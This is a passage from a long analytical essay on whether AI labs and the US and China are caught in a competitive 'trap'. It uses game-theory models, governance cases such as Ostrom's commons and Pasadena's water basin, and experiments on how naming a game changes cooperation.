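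The description affects people differently. Coxon had worked under the same pressure as the colleagues who accepted the race, and he quit. The 1,171 employees who signed in July had presumably heard the description too. It could still increase racing overall if it makes some people angry but leads others to accept the race and keep building the models. But it is not clear how many people respond in each way, or whether those who stayed would have left if nobody had mentioned a trap.

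### Decisions with names attached

Eumans is critical of the AI race, but it wrote of the September events, "This is not a story about bad people," and blamed "a system that rewards speed". Coxon's account gives this some support. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, and that his concern was the pressure itself. But people approve training runs, set release dates and turn down delays, and blaming the system leaves out their choices.

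In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace writes that the common view that coordinating to stop dangerous AI is incredibly hard sounds believable as long as it stays abstract. She then names four people who say AI poses a huge risk but build it anyway: Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei. If they met and decided they wanted to pause together, she asks, would it really not happen? She grants that the leader of China would have to be involved, and asks what exactly the problem is there too.

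Her question is fair, because anyone who calls the competition a trap has to say what the obstacle is. There are some possible answers. American competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing to limit their output, which is why Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver. The four men also answer to boards and investors who could replace them, and a fifth company could carry on if these four stopped. But these are separate obstacles that specific people can work to remove, and the word "trap" makes them sound like one thing that nobody can do anything about.

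Arbel and Tokson write that an attempt to win a race undermines safety either by creating real pressure or by giving "a convenient alibi to labs that deprioritize safety". The two cases look much the same from outside, since in both a company cuts corners and blames the competition. Some companies also influence how others describe their situation. Altman told reporters, according to Axios, that OpenAI helped shape the language of the July statement. Nobody has said which words came from OpenAI, and its help may have made the text stronger, but one of the companies described as being under pressure still helped write the description.

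One way to tell whether competition forces a company to race or only gives it an excuse is to look at what the company does about the rules. A hockey player who wants a helmet rule but skates bareheaded until the league adopts one is in a trap, while a player who pays for a campaign against the rule is not. Transformer's account of how technology companies used the idea of a race with China documents some of what they did.

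In 2017 China's State Council announced its aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending.

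Companies and investors then used the argument against particular laws. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In 2025 a group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and the group's chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China get ahead. OpenAI's comments on the federal AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every proposal, including one to relax copyright restrictions on training data. Later that year OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, which raised over $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda".

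Transformer's writer acknowledges that some of the people making these arguments believed them. The article also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, was formerly called Open Philanthropy, which it names among the foundations that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about China.

Many of the people in this history of race-to-win rhetoric have never called the competition a trap, so the history counts against the trap description only to the extent that the same companies use both. A company that opposes a safety rule for everyone because its country must win cannot easily claim that only the lack of such a rule keeps it racing. Andreessen Horowitz and Meta do badly by this standard, and OpenAI's record up to 2025 is not much better. Amodei does better, since he has long argued for regulation, but he has also been a leading advocate of the chip controls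 that Beijing regards as hostile. Whether real pressure would excuse the people who give in to it is a separate moral question.

Alexander Wendt, a scholar of international relations, made a deeper version of this objection about states. Many of his colleagues held that states must compete for power because no government stands above them to keep the peace. In his 1992 article *Anarchy Is What States Make of It*, Wendt replied that the absence of a world government does not by itself determine whether states treat one another as enemies. Americans did not fear British missiles the way they feared Soviet ones. He imagined two parties meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, the other interprets it and responds, and after many rounds each has learned whether the other is an enemy or a friend. If states now live in a world where each looks out only for itself, he wrote, that is "due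 to process, not structure".

If Wendt is right, the payoffs in the AI race can change, but the trap description treats them as fixed. The payoff of 3 that each side gets for racing alone depends on how much each government values being ahead of the other, which depends on how they have treated each other so far. Wendt's example of change was the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose leaders reconsidered what kind of rival they faced and made unilateral concessions so that the West would reconsider too.

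Wendt also accepted that rivalry is hard to undo once states have learned it, because the system then rewards those who compete and punishes those who do not. Defenders of the description can therefore reasonably reply that Washington and Beijing may have created their rivalry themselves and may still be unable to abandon it safely this year. His argument also fits companies less well than states, because a company's wish for revenue does not depend on how its rivals have treated it.

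### Missing players

The usual payoff table has two players, either companies or countries, and leaves out everyone else. Eumans objects that decisions affecting everyone are made in a contest where "no one at the table is there to represent the public". *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The questions differed, and the polls did not measure how much people would give up for a slower pace. But a voter who believes that only companies and governments can end the race has little reason to push for a slower pace.

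The trap description also leaves out employees, although a company cannot race without them. Scott (2026), in *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks*, reports that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, has written an open letter asking workers at frontier companies to consider leaving. Countries other than the United States and China are missing too. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle argues that the leading companies are fighting over market share and that people wrongly project this fight on to nations. For every other country, the arms-race metaphor makes AI policy look like a matter of choosing a side. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, adds that it leads Western policymakers to overlook forums in which countries already cooperate on using AI. Both essays criticize the idea of a contest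 between superpowers, but the trap description often features the same two countries.

The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, apply this criticism to the trap description itself. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026) describes two collective-action problems, a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the argument "If we slow down, China wins" against binding regulation at home. The essay calls the outer race "the inner one's best excuse", so ending the global race would remove that excuse for the domestic one.

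Landemore and Tang think that both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, so the players need assurance more than coercion. That requires verification and a witness all sides believe. Embedded evaluators could do some of the verification, but a company that chooses its own evaluators and sets their risk thresholds will not reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

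Such an assembly would have no police or courts, so it could not make Beijing or OpenAI do anything. Its influence would depend on how hard governments found it to ignore. Ordinary people have written the rules for a frightening technology before, at a local level. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts how Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide in 1976 whether Harvard could build a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which means splicing genes from one species into another. The city appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they allowed the research under safeguards much like those scientists had recommended the year before. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city, which Observer attributes to its clear rules. But Cambridge had authority over a building inside its limits, and no city or assembly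 has such authority over AI companies around the world.

Elinor Ostrom gave the general form of this objection in her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. She accepted the prisoner's dilemma as a model but thought it dangerous as a metaphor for making policy. The model holds the rules fixed so that theorists can analyse the choice, and policymakers who borrow it then assume that the rules are fixed in reality too, unless an outside authority changes them. The prisoners cannot alter the prosecutor's offer because "they are in jail", but fishers, farmers and herders can often change the rules they face. Her objection applies to the trap description itself, even without any race-to-win rhetoric.

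Elinor Ostrom's cases show how people escape such traps. By the 1970s, about a hundred fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, were fighting over the best fishing spots. After years of trial and error, their cooperative listed the licensed boats and the spots, and each September the fishers drew lots for the spots. Every boat then moved one spot east each day until January, and one spot west each day after that. Everyone got a turn at the good spots, and the fisher whose turn it was had good reason to watch for intruders.

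Another case looks more like AI. Cities and water companies near Pasadena, California, drew on the same underground basin, and each pumped as fast as it could, partly because heavy pumping strengthened its legal claim to the water. Ostrom called this a pumping race. Pasadena took the others to court in 1937, and the court had state engineers work out how much water the basin could safely supply, which was less than the users were taking. Nearly all of the users then negotiated a settlement that cut everyone's share in proportion, with an official to monitor it, and the court made it binding. The users had help from judges and public engineers, and a payoff table that lists only rival pumpers leaves that help out.

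People who favour describing the trap can also cite these cases as support. The fishers and the water companies changed their rules after they understood that unrestrained use was hurting all of them. Ostrom's list of conditions that make such a change more likely starts with most users agreeing that they will be harmed if they do not adopt new rules. On this view, an accurate description is the first step, as the hopeful argument says.

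I think the reply works against anyone who wants people to stop mentioning the problem, but it does not justify every version of the trap description. Pasadena's water companies knew that the basin was running down and that a court could change their rights to it. Someone who tells an audience only that no company can stop alone describes the problem but omits that an institution could change the rules. The description is less likely to serve as an excuse if it names the legislature, court or agency that could do so and reports which companies are asking it to.

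Ostrom studied only shared resources within a single country, each used by 50 to 15,000 people, so her cases offer little evidence about rivals with no shared court. AI has also not met the first condition on her list. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's September essay, The New Indian Express reported.

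## Whether AI competition really has the structure of a trap

The case for calling AI competition a trap depends on the description being true. Choosing payoffs that produce a prisoner's dilemma doesn't show that AI developers face one. A better test starts with what developers could win, what they would lose in a catastrophe and how likely a catastrophe is, then works out which game they are playing.

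### One contest, several games

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a prize worth *V* = 10, and a catastrophe would cost each of them *L* = 100. The probability of catastrophe is *r* if one of them races and *R* if both do. If both hold back, nothing goes wrong and they split the prize, so each gets *V*/2, which is 5. The other payoffs are:

- Racing alone: (1 − *r*)*V* − *rL*. The racer takes the whole prize unless there is a catastrophe.
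- Both racing: (1 − *R*)*V*/2 − *RL*. Each has an even chance of the prize.
- Holding back alone: −*rL*. The restrained developer wins nothing and still suffers any catastrophe.

With *r* at 2%, for example, racing alone is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8.

| Danger if one races / both race | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% / 5% | 5 | 7.8 | −0.25 | −2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
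| 6% / 8% | 5 | 3.4 | −3.4 | −6 | Assurance game |
| 10% / 15% | 5 | −1 | −10.75 | −10 | Restraint is always best |

If the danger is 2% when one side races and 5% when both do, A does better by racing whatever B does. If the figures are 6% and 8%, A does best to copy B. If they are 10% and 15%, A should hold back even if B races, because a second racer adds five points of danger, which outweighs an even chance at the prize. In that case, A and B don't need a treaty to avoid a race, as long as both have an accurate idea of the danger.

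The prize, the loss from a catastrophe and the rivals are the same in every row. Only the probabilities differ, so the right name for the game depends on what the developers believe about risk. Calling AI competition a prisoner's dilemma implies a fairly optimistic view of how dangerous AI is, because with these payoffs racing alone beats shared restraint only if *r* is below *V*/(2(*V* + *L*)), or about 4.5%.

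That threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. The threshold falls to 0.5% if the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, and rises to 25% if the loss is 10. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so a board that cares only about the share price could be in a prisoner's dilemma at a level of risk that would make a government stop.

The numbers can also produce a game of chicken, which people rarely mention in this debate. If the danger is 2% with one racer and 8% with two, A wants to race if B holds back (7.8 against 5) but wants to hold back if B races (−2 against −3.4). A developer in this game gains by convincing its rival that it will race no matter what, so race-to-win rhetoric could be a sensible tactic, while a promise to hold back would invite the rival to race.

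A and B may also disagree about the risk. If A believes the figures are 2% and 5% while B believes they are 6% and 8%, they are in the mixed case, where A's payoffs lead both to race. B's promises cannot change this, but evidence that persuades A of B's figures could.

### What a second racer adds

A philosophy teacher makes a similar argument in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and nobody gains or loses anything if neither builds it. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe reaches 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

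The post also points out that fear of losing does not affect the point at which the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In the A and B example, that happens once shared restraint beats racing alone, and A does not lose to B in either outcome. But fear of losing does affect how much trust the players need. At 6% and 8%, A should hold back if it is at least 62% sure that B will. If losing to B lowered A's payoff by a further 10, A would have to be 82% sure. So people who dread a Chinese victory can accept that the game is a stag hunt and still doubt that the two sides will ever trust each other enough.

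Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the threat of even a severe catastrophe won't stop developers from racing if everyone suffers it whoever causes it, though many people expect that it would. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50% whether one developer races or two. If B races, A's expected payoff is −47.5 if it also races and −50 if it sits out. At a 90% risk, the figures are −89.5 and −90. A faces the same expected loss from the catastrophe either way, so only the chance of winning affects its choice. Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy a technology at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

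The cancellation only happens when the rival is already racing. If B holds back at a 50% risk, A gets 5 by holding back and −45 by racing. This is still an assurance game, because the players could have avoided the race, though it is very hard to leave once it has started. Tan makes the same point when comparing this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation. In the RAND model, players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan's players start with an opponent who is speeding up by default.

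The cancellation also requires that A's racing add no danger, so that *R* = *r*. In general, A compares its expected prize, (1 − *R*)*V*/2, with the expected loss from the danger it adds, (*R* − *r*)*L*. A developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals may even believe that joining the race makes everyone safer. If a reckless B racing alone would cause a catastrophe 10% of the time, and competition from a careful A would cut that to 8%, A gets −3.4 by racing and −10 by staying out.

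The structure of the competition depends heavily on whether one more racer makes the world more dangerous. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If a second racer raised the danger from 10% to 15%, and a catastrophe were ten times as bad as the prize is good, each would do better to stop, whatever the others did. Since neither has stopped, they may think their own companies add little danger, or they may value the prize far more highly than this example assumes. A commenter on the post noted that fast progress could determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Calling the competition a trap hides these assumptions, and outsiders could check at least the one about added danger.

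Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. One is to make the developer liable for the harm to both players, which is twice the harm to itself. No court could collect after an extinction, but Tan thinks the threat would still deter developers, because the same failure could also cause smaller disasters that leave someone to sue. The other is to make the winner share the prize. In the 2% and 5% case, suppose a law makes any winner hand over half. If the other developer holds back, a developer then gets 5 by holding back and 2.9 by racing. If the other races, it gets 2.9 by holding back and −0.25 by racing. Restraint is therefore the best choice whatever the other does, and nobody has to inspect anything, but prize-sharing only works if the winner cannot refuse to pay.

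### Companies that race at a loss

Economic models of competing firms support part of the trap description. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed, which raises their chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows them down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so the risk goes up. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. The 6% and 8% row of the table shows how this can happen with only two firms. Each expects to lose 3.4 if both race, but would expect to lose 6 if it stopped alone.

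The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model in which one company can slow the race by itself. If a firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, it reduces the pressure on its competitors, who should then slow down and put more into safety, and everyone can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because rivals would not respond to a firm that could quietly speed up again. The result comes from a working paper and nobody has tested it on real AI companies, but it gives a company that says it is trapped something to try.

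It also matters which limits the companies would accept. Bueno de Mesquita et al. find that when there are few firms, giving each one more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety. A cap that limits every firm's computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) looks at what happens after firms agree to slow down. Firms can race at full speed or pace at a fraction *g* of it. In its formulas, a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. A firm that secretly returns to full speed builds a lead before its rival notices.

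In this model, racing together is a stable outcome no matter how great the danger is. Pacing together is never stable if the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), and always stable if it is at least (1 − *g*)α. Suppose that α is 40% a year, β is 20%, and pacing means going at half speed. Pacing then fails if the yearly danger is below 10% and holds if it is 20% or more. Between those levels, whether pacing holds depends on how quickly the rival would notice cheating, so an embedded evaluator could help.

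The lower threshold equals the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing together instead of pacing together. Below it, the firms have no shared wish to slow down, so they are not in a trap, though their racing may still endanger everyone else.

### Superpowers

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. If superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, China would have a reason to attack the American project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, a few people could use it to overpower their own government. They conclude that both countries should prefer mutual restraint, which makes the competition a trust dilemma (also called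 an assurance game).

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A country should then hold back if it is more than 11% sure that the other will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, it would have to be more than 50% sure. They use this to argue that verification can be far from perfect and still work. But the result depends heavily on the gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and racing alone, and they get that gap by assuming that leaders would find the dangers of racing as compelling as they do.

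They also describe a case in which a self-interested government would race. Suppose American leaders think building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and not building it carries a 20% chance that China will. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. An agreement could reverse that choice by cutting the chance that China builds it to below 10%. The American decision depends on a guess about what China will do, and a false belief that China is racing can raise that guess.

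In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the prisoner's dilemma that racers have in mind, where racing alone gives 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They first cut the value of mutual racing to 1, because a race raises several separate risks and leaves less time for safety research and new laws. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then cut racing alone from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not bring military dominance and a rival might steal the model or sabotage the project. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

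That conclusion is correct only in the strict sense. With their final numbers, a country gets 3 whether or not it races if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so any doubt about the rival is a reason to race. Trust can give a country a reason to hold back only if the payoff for racing alone is below 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that the numbers only illustrate an ordering, and they suggest that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance, which would make the payoffs support their argument more strongly. They also propose deterrence and enforceable agreements, which could lower the payoff for racing alone.

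They doubt that governments were in a race at all at the time of writing. Governments had invested little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved freely between companies and countries, and developers released many leading models for anyone to download. This is better evidence about governments than about companies, whose employees complain of intense competitive pressure.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a country would rather stop racing. The New Indian Express applied this KU Leuven model to President Trump's remark about winning AI. In the model, a country that races improves its chance of winning but accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, while a country that pauses takes no such risk. The model expresses the cost of a catastrophe, *C*, as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

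The formulas in the paper's appendix give thresholds for two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, with moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Both race if *C* is below about 0.76, they are in an assurance game if it is between 0.76 and 2.2, and each should pause whatever the other does if it is above 2.2. If they are surer about the technology, the thresholds rise to about 1.6 and 8.9, because cutting corners then gives a bigger advantage. All four thresholds are below the tenfold loss in the A and B example, so on this model anyone who thinks losing control of superintelligence would be ten times as bad as winning is good should favour a pause.

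The model also covers countries with unequal capabilities. With a large enough lead, the front-runner does best to pause even if the laggard races, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard still races unless *C* is above about 2.1, assuming a lead twice as large as the model's measure of uncertainty. Roussel and his co-authors call this situation "subversion". A leader in this position is not in a trap, though it might claim to be, and only the laggard would need persuading to accept a safety agreement.

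Roussel and colleagues' paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and in their model each country chooses only once. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The paper argues that states increasingly see the danger, citing open letters, polls, the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI and the safety institutes that governments later set up. But it quotes only one result from each poll, so the polling shows that many Americans are worried without showing that their worry is growing. The model depends on how governments see the danger, and the US government seems to have become less concerned, since President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025.

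### What rivals know and what they believe

Even if the type of game depends on the players' beliefs, sharing information doesn't always help. Armstrong and colleagues found that the effect depends on what the information is about. In one case of their race model, two teams would each be as unhappy to see the other win as to see a disaster, and the highest capability a team can have, μ, is 2, which makes capability count for more than risk-taking. If neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%. If both know both capabilities, it is 42%.

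A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning safely, so it takes risks. When capabilities are public, the leader bases its safety level on how close the second team is. With a gap of 0.3 in this example, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3 to stay ahead, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about their relative positions have no such reason to reduce safety. But if the teams dislike each other less and risk-taking matters more than skill, it can be safer for them to know everyone's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

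This matters for verification, because an evaluator who tells competitors how far each company has got may speed up a close race. Reporting only whether each company is keeping its commitments avoids this problem. Companies are unlikely to keep their capabilities completely secret, but their rivals are not well informed either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may reach very different conclusions about who is ahead.

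Information about the danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but only if the rival believes it. Suppose A privately thinks the danger is 2% if one side races and 5% if both do, but tells B that the figures are 6% and 8% and promises to hold back. If B believes both statements and holds back, A can race alone and get 7.8. If B ignores them and races too, A gets −0.25. A can therefore gain by exaggerating the danger, and because B knows this, B may dismiss even an honest warning.

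*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two AI labs, each with its own private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to pay for a safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. In the model, the labs fear losing their place in the race, so they require too high a level of risk before they will act, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. A lab that releases only its most alarming evidence makes things worse, because its rival trusts the shared evidence less. Warnings are most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence itself.

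A rival that cannot check a chief executive's frank talk about danger may take it for a sales pitch or a trick. Chief executives who hope such talk will start a negotiation would do better to let competitors' researchers rerun the tests, even though this reveals something about their models.

### Who gains and who loses

All of these models assume that the players would be better off with shared restraint, at least above some level of risk. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2020) questions the equivalent assumption about climate change. Using data, archives and interviews, Aklin and Mildenberger found weak evidence for the usual account that countries fail to cut emissions because each wants to free-ride on the others. Governments adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries were doing or whether a treaty against free-riding was in place. Aklin and Mildenberger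 argue that these patterns fit just as well with a conflict inside each country between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose, such as coal companies, which would lose from a carbon tax even if every country adopted one.

The same could be true of AI. Suppose that a binding limit would halve the value of the prize, so each developer gets 2.5 under it, and that the chance of catastrophe is only 1% if one races and 2% if both do. If both race, each expects 2.9, so both prefer the race even to a limit that binds them equally. Now add a member of the public who gets none of the prize but loses 100 in a catastrophe. That person expects −2 from the race and 0 from the limit, and so prefers the limit. Trust between the developers would not resolve their disagreement with the public.

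From outside, a conflict like this looks much like a trap until someone proposes a rule that binds all the companies. In the 2% and 5% prisoner's dilemma, a binding rule raises each developer's payoff from −0.25 to 5, so each should be willing to spend a lot to get it. In the conflict with the public, the rule lowers each developer's payoff by 0.4, so each should spend money to stop it. The payoffs support the test that separated the two kinds of hockey player, which is whether the companies press for limits that bind everyone, including themselves.

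Bueno de Mesquita draws the same inference from the Chicago model. Executives who warn about AI while investing billions in it may want regulation because "common constraints reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". On that view, a company can support a binding rule entirely out of self-interest, so evidence that its motives are commercial does not refute the trap description.

But a company that asks for rules passes the test only if it would give something up under them. A market leader may welcome a licence fee that its smaller rivals can't pay, or a freeze that locks in its lead. A company also risks little by asking for regulation in general terms when nobody expects Congress to act, so its position on a particular bill that might pass is better evidence than a speech or an essay. The calls for binding rules that several companies made in 2026 need checking on both counts.

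A company can also oppose a rule without failing the test. A developer in a real trap might reasonably oppose a rule that binds only itself, or only companies in one country, because its rivals would carry on, but it should then support a wider rule. A company that opposes a state law, saying that only a national law will work, and later opposes the national law, saying that only a treaty will work, may not want any limit. A company that would prefer to stop regardless of what others did, as in the 10% and 15% case, does not need a law.

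Aklin and Mildenberger's argument carries over to companies more easily than to superpowers. Cutting emissions alone costs a country money but does not usually leave it at the mercy of a rival, whereas many American officials think a country that slows AI alone would be. Climate researchers can also compare many governments over decades, while researchers studying AI competition have only a handful of companies and two leading countries to compare.

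The test may well give different results for different companies. Some could be in a prisoner's dilemma and want a binding rule, while others may expect to earn more from the race than from any limit on it. Legislators could win the support of the first group by assuring them that the rule would bind everyone, but they would have to pass it over the second group's opposition.

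## What experiments show about describing a situation as a contest

A developer that would hold back if others did has to guess what the others will do. The way the competition is described can change that guess even if the payoffs stay the same. Experimenters can measure this kind of effect by offering two groups the same choices for the same money, giving the game a different name in each group, and counting how many people cooperate.

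### One game with two names

Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2004. The economist Mollerstrom describes it in her Harvard dissertation. Pairs drawn from 48 male college students played seven rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, called the Wall Street Game for some and the Community Game for others. Cooperation was about 35 percentage points higher under the Community name. Peers had picked the students based on how likely they seemed to cooperate, but these reputations did not predict who did.

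The same researchers repeated the experiment with 40 Israeli pilot trainees, using the names Bursa Game (after the stock exchange) and Kommuna Game, and again found more cooperation under the communal name. The trainees predicted more cooperation in the Kommuna Game, while their flight instructors predicted no difference. College students who had not played also failed to foresee the size of the effect. Outsiders seem to underestimate how much the name of a situation affects how people act in it.

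*Social framing effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) used a single round, because a selfish player in a seven-round game might cooperate early to keep a partner cooperating. The decision-makers were 448 first-year microeconomics students in Stockholm. If both students in a pair cooperated, each got 50 kronor, or about $7. If both defected, each got 20. If only one defected, that student got 80 and the other got 5. When both students made a real choice, 26.4% cooperated if the game was called the Stock Market Game and 44.9% if it was called the Community Game.

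A game's name should not affect how people play if they care only about money, since defecting pays more whatever the partner does. Ellingsen and colleagues considered three ways the word "community" might increase cooperation. It might make people more generous, make them want to look generous, or make them expect their partner to cooperate.

Expectations can matter only if some players would rather not cheat a partner who cooperates. Suppose a player dislikes being ahead of her partner, and each krona of advantage bothers her as much as losing half a krona. If she cheats a cooperator, she gets 80 kronor and her partner gets 5, so the outcome is worth 80 − 37.5 = 42.5 to her, less than the 50 she gets by cooperating. If her partner defects, she still does better to defect (20 against 5). She is therefore in an assurance game, even though the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma.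 If *p* is the chance that her partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 50*p* + 5(1 − *p*) and defecting is worth 42.5*p* + 20(1 − *p*), so she should cooperate when *p* is above two-thirds. A name for the game that raises *p* from 60% to 70% changes her choice without changing her preferences.

To separate the explanations, the researchers told some students that a computer would choose for their partner, copying how often real players had cooperated, and that the partner knew nothing about the game. The gap between the names almost disappeared, with 26.8% cooperating in the Stock Market Game and 28.7% in the Community Game. This counts against the idea that the word "community" makes people more generous. A simple explanation based on expectations doesn't fit either, since the computer was imitating real players. The researchers favour the explanation that people will give up money for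 a partner who has probably chosen to cooperate, but not for one whose cooperation came from a machine.

In a later experiment, 137 students chose while a passive partner watched. The game's name again made no significant difference, so people were probably not cooperating to impress anyone. In another, 272 students played in turn, and second movers said how they would respond to each possible choice by the first mover. Neither first nor second movers cooperated significantly more in the Community Game. The second movers provide the clearer test because they can respond to their partner's actual move and don't have to guess it.

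The three experiments took place between 2006 and 2009, and Mollerstrom acknowledges that the financial crisis may have changed how students reacted to the words "stock market" in the last one. She also calls for a single study that compares simultaneous play with taking turns. *Do People Care about Social Context* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) tested the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. The game's name did not change how much people gave. Since the person deciding has nobody's behaviour to predict, this result further supports the view that names affect play by changing what people expect others to do.

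### How reliable the effect is

Names do not always have this effect. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (2023) collects the earlier experiments on game names. Six of them compared a communal name with a commercial or otherwise less friendly one and reported the size of the difference in cooperation. A plus sign means people cooperated more under the communal name.

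| Year | Names compared | Players and rounds | People | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Community, Wall Street | 2 players, 7 rounds | 48 | +34.6 |
| 2009 | Community, Stock Exchange | 4 players, 1 round | 93 | −0.5 |
| 2012 | Community, Stock Market | 2 players, 1 round | 448 | +18.5 |
| 2014 | Teamwork, Paying Taxes | 4 players, 1 round | 528 | +8.7 |
| 2015 | Community, Banker | 2 players, 1 round | 52 | −8.9 |
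| 2020 | Community, Stock Exchange | 2 players, 1 round | 204 | +10.7 |

Of the six experiments, the smallest found the largest effect, and the results of two went in the opposite direction. Four more experiments compared a special name with a neutral one, and none found a statistically significant difference. The neutral comparison matters for the debate about AI because critics of race talk assume that it makes people compete harder than they would if nobody described the situation. A gap between "Wall Street" and "Community" could come entirely from the friendly name making people more cooperative.

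The 2023 article also reports an experiment with 188 people at the Swiss university ETH Zurich that included a neutral name for the game. Players in groups of four each had 20 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so each point put in returned 0.4 points to every player, including the one who contributed it. Each player ended with 32 points if everyone put in everything, and with 20 if nobody put in anything.

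In a single round, the game's name made no significant difference, and the average contribution was between 10 and 12 points under every name. The players then played ten rounds, with new partners each time, and contributed an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game, 8.3 in a game called simply "Game" and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. Contributions were significantly higher in the Community Game than in the other two, but the difference between the Wall Street Game and the neutral game was not significant. On this evidence, persuading people that they share a project increases cooperation more than avoiding talk of a race.

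Calling the game the Community Game mostly affected people who had shown in a separate test that they cared somewhat about others' earnings. Under that name, their average contribution fell only from 76% to 67% of their points over the ten rounds. Players who cared mainly about themselves contributed less and less whatever the game was called.

A name can also have the opposite of its intended effect. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that players in a repeated game with leaders and followers contributed more when the experimenters called it the Wall Street game than when they called it the Community game. The difference disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' expectations of one another, which again suggests that names act through expectations. The expectations a name creates also depend on who hears it. Walkowitz and Goerg (2007), in *The Janus Face of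 Cooperation*, presented the same dilemma to Palestinian and Israeli participants in positive or negative terms. The Palestinians cooperated substantially more under the positive version, while the wording made no difference to the Israelis. American and Chinese officials may likewise interpret the word "race" differently.

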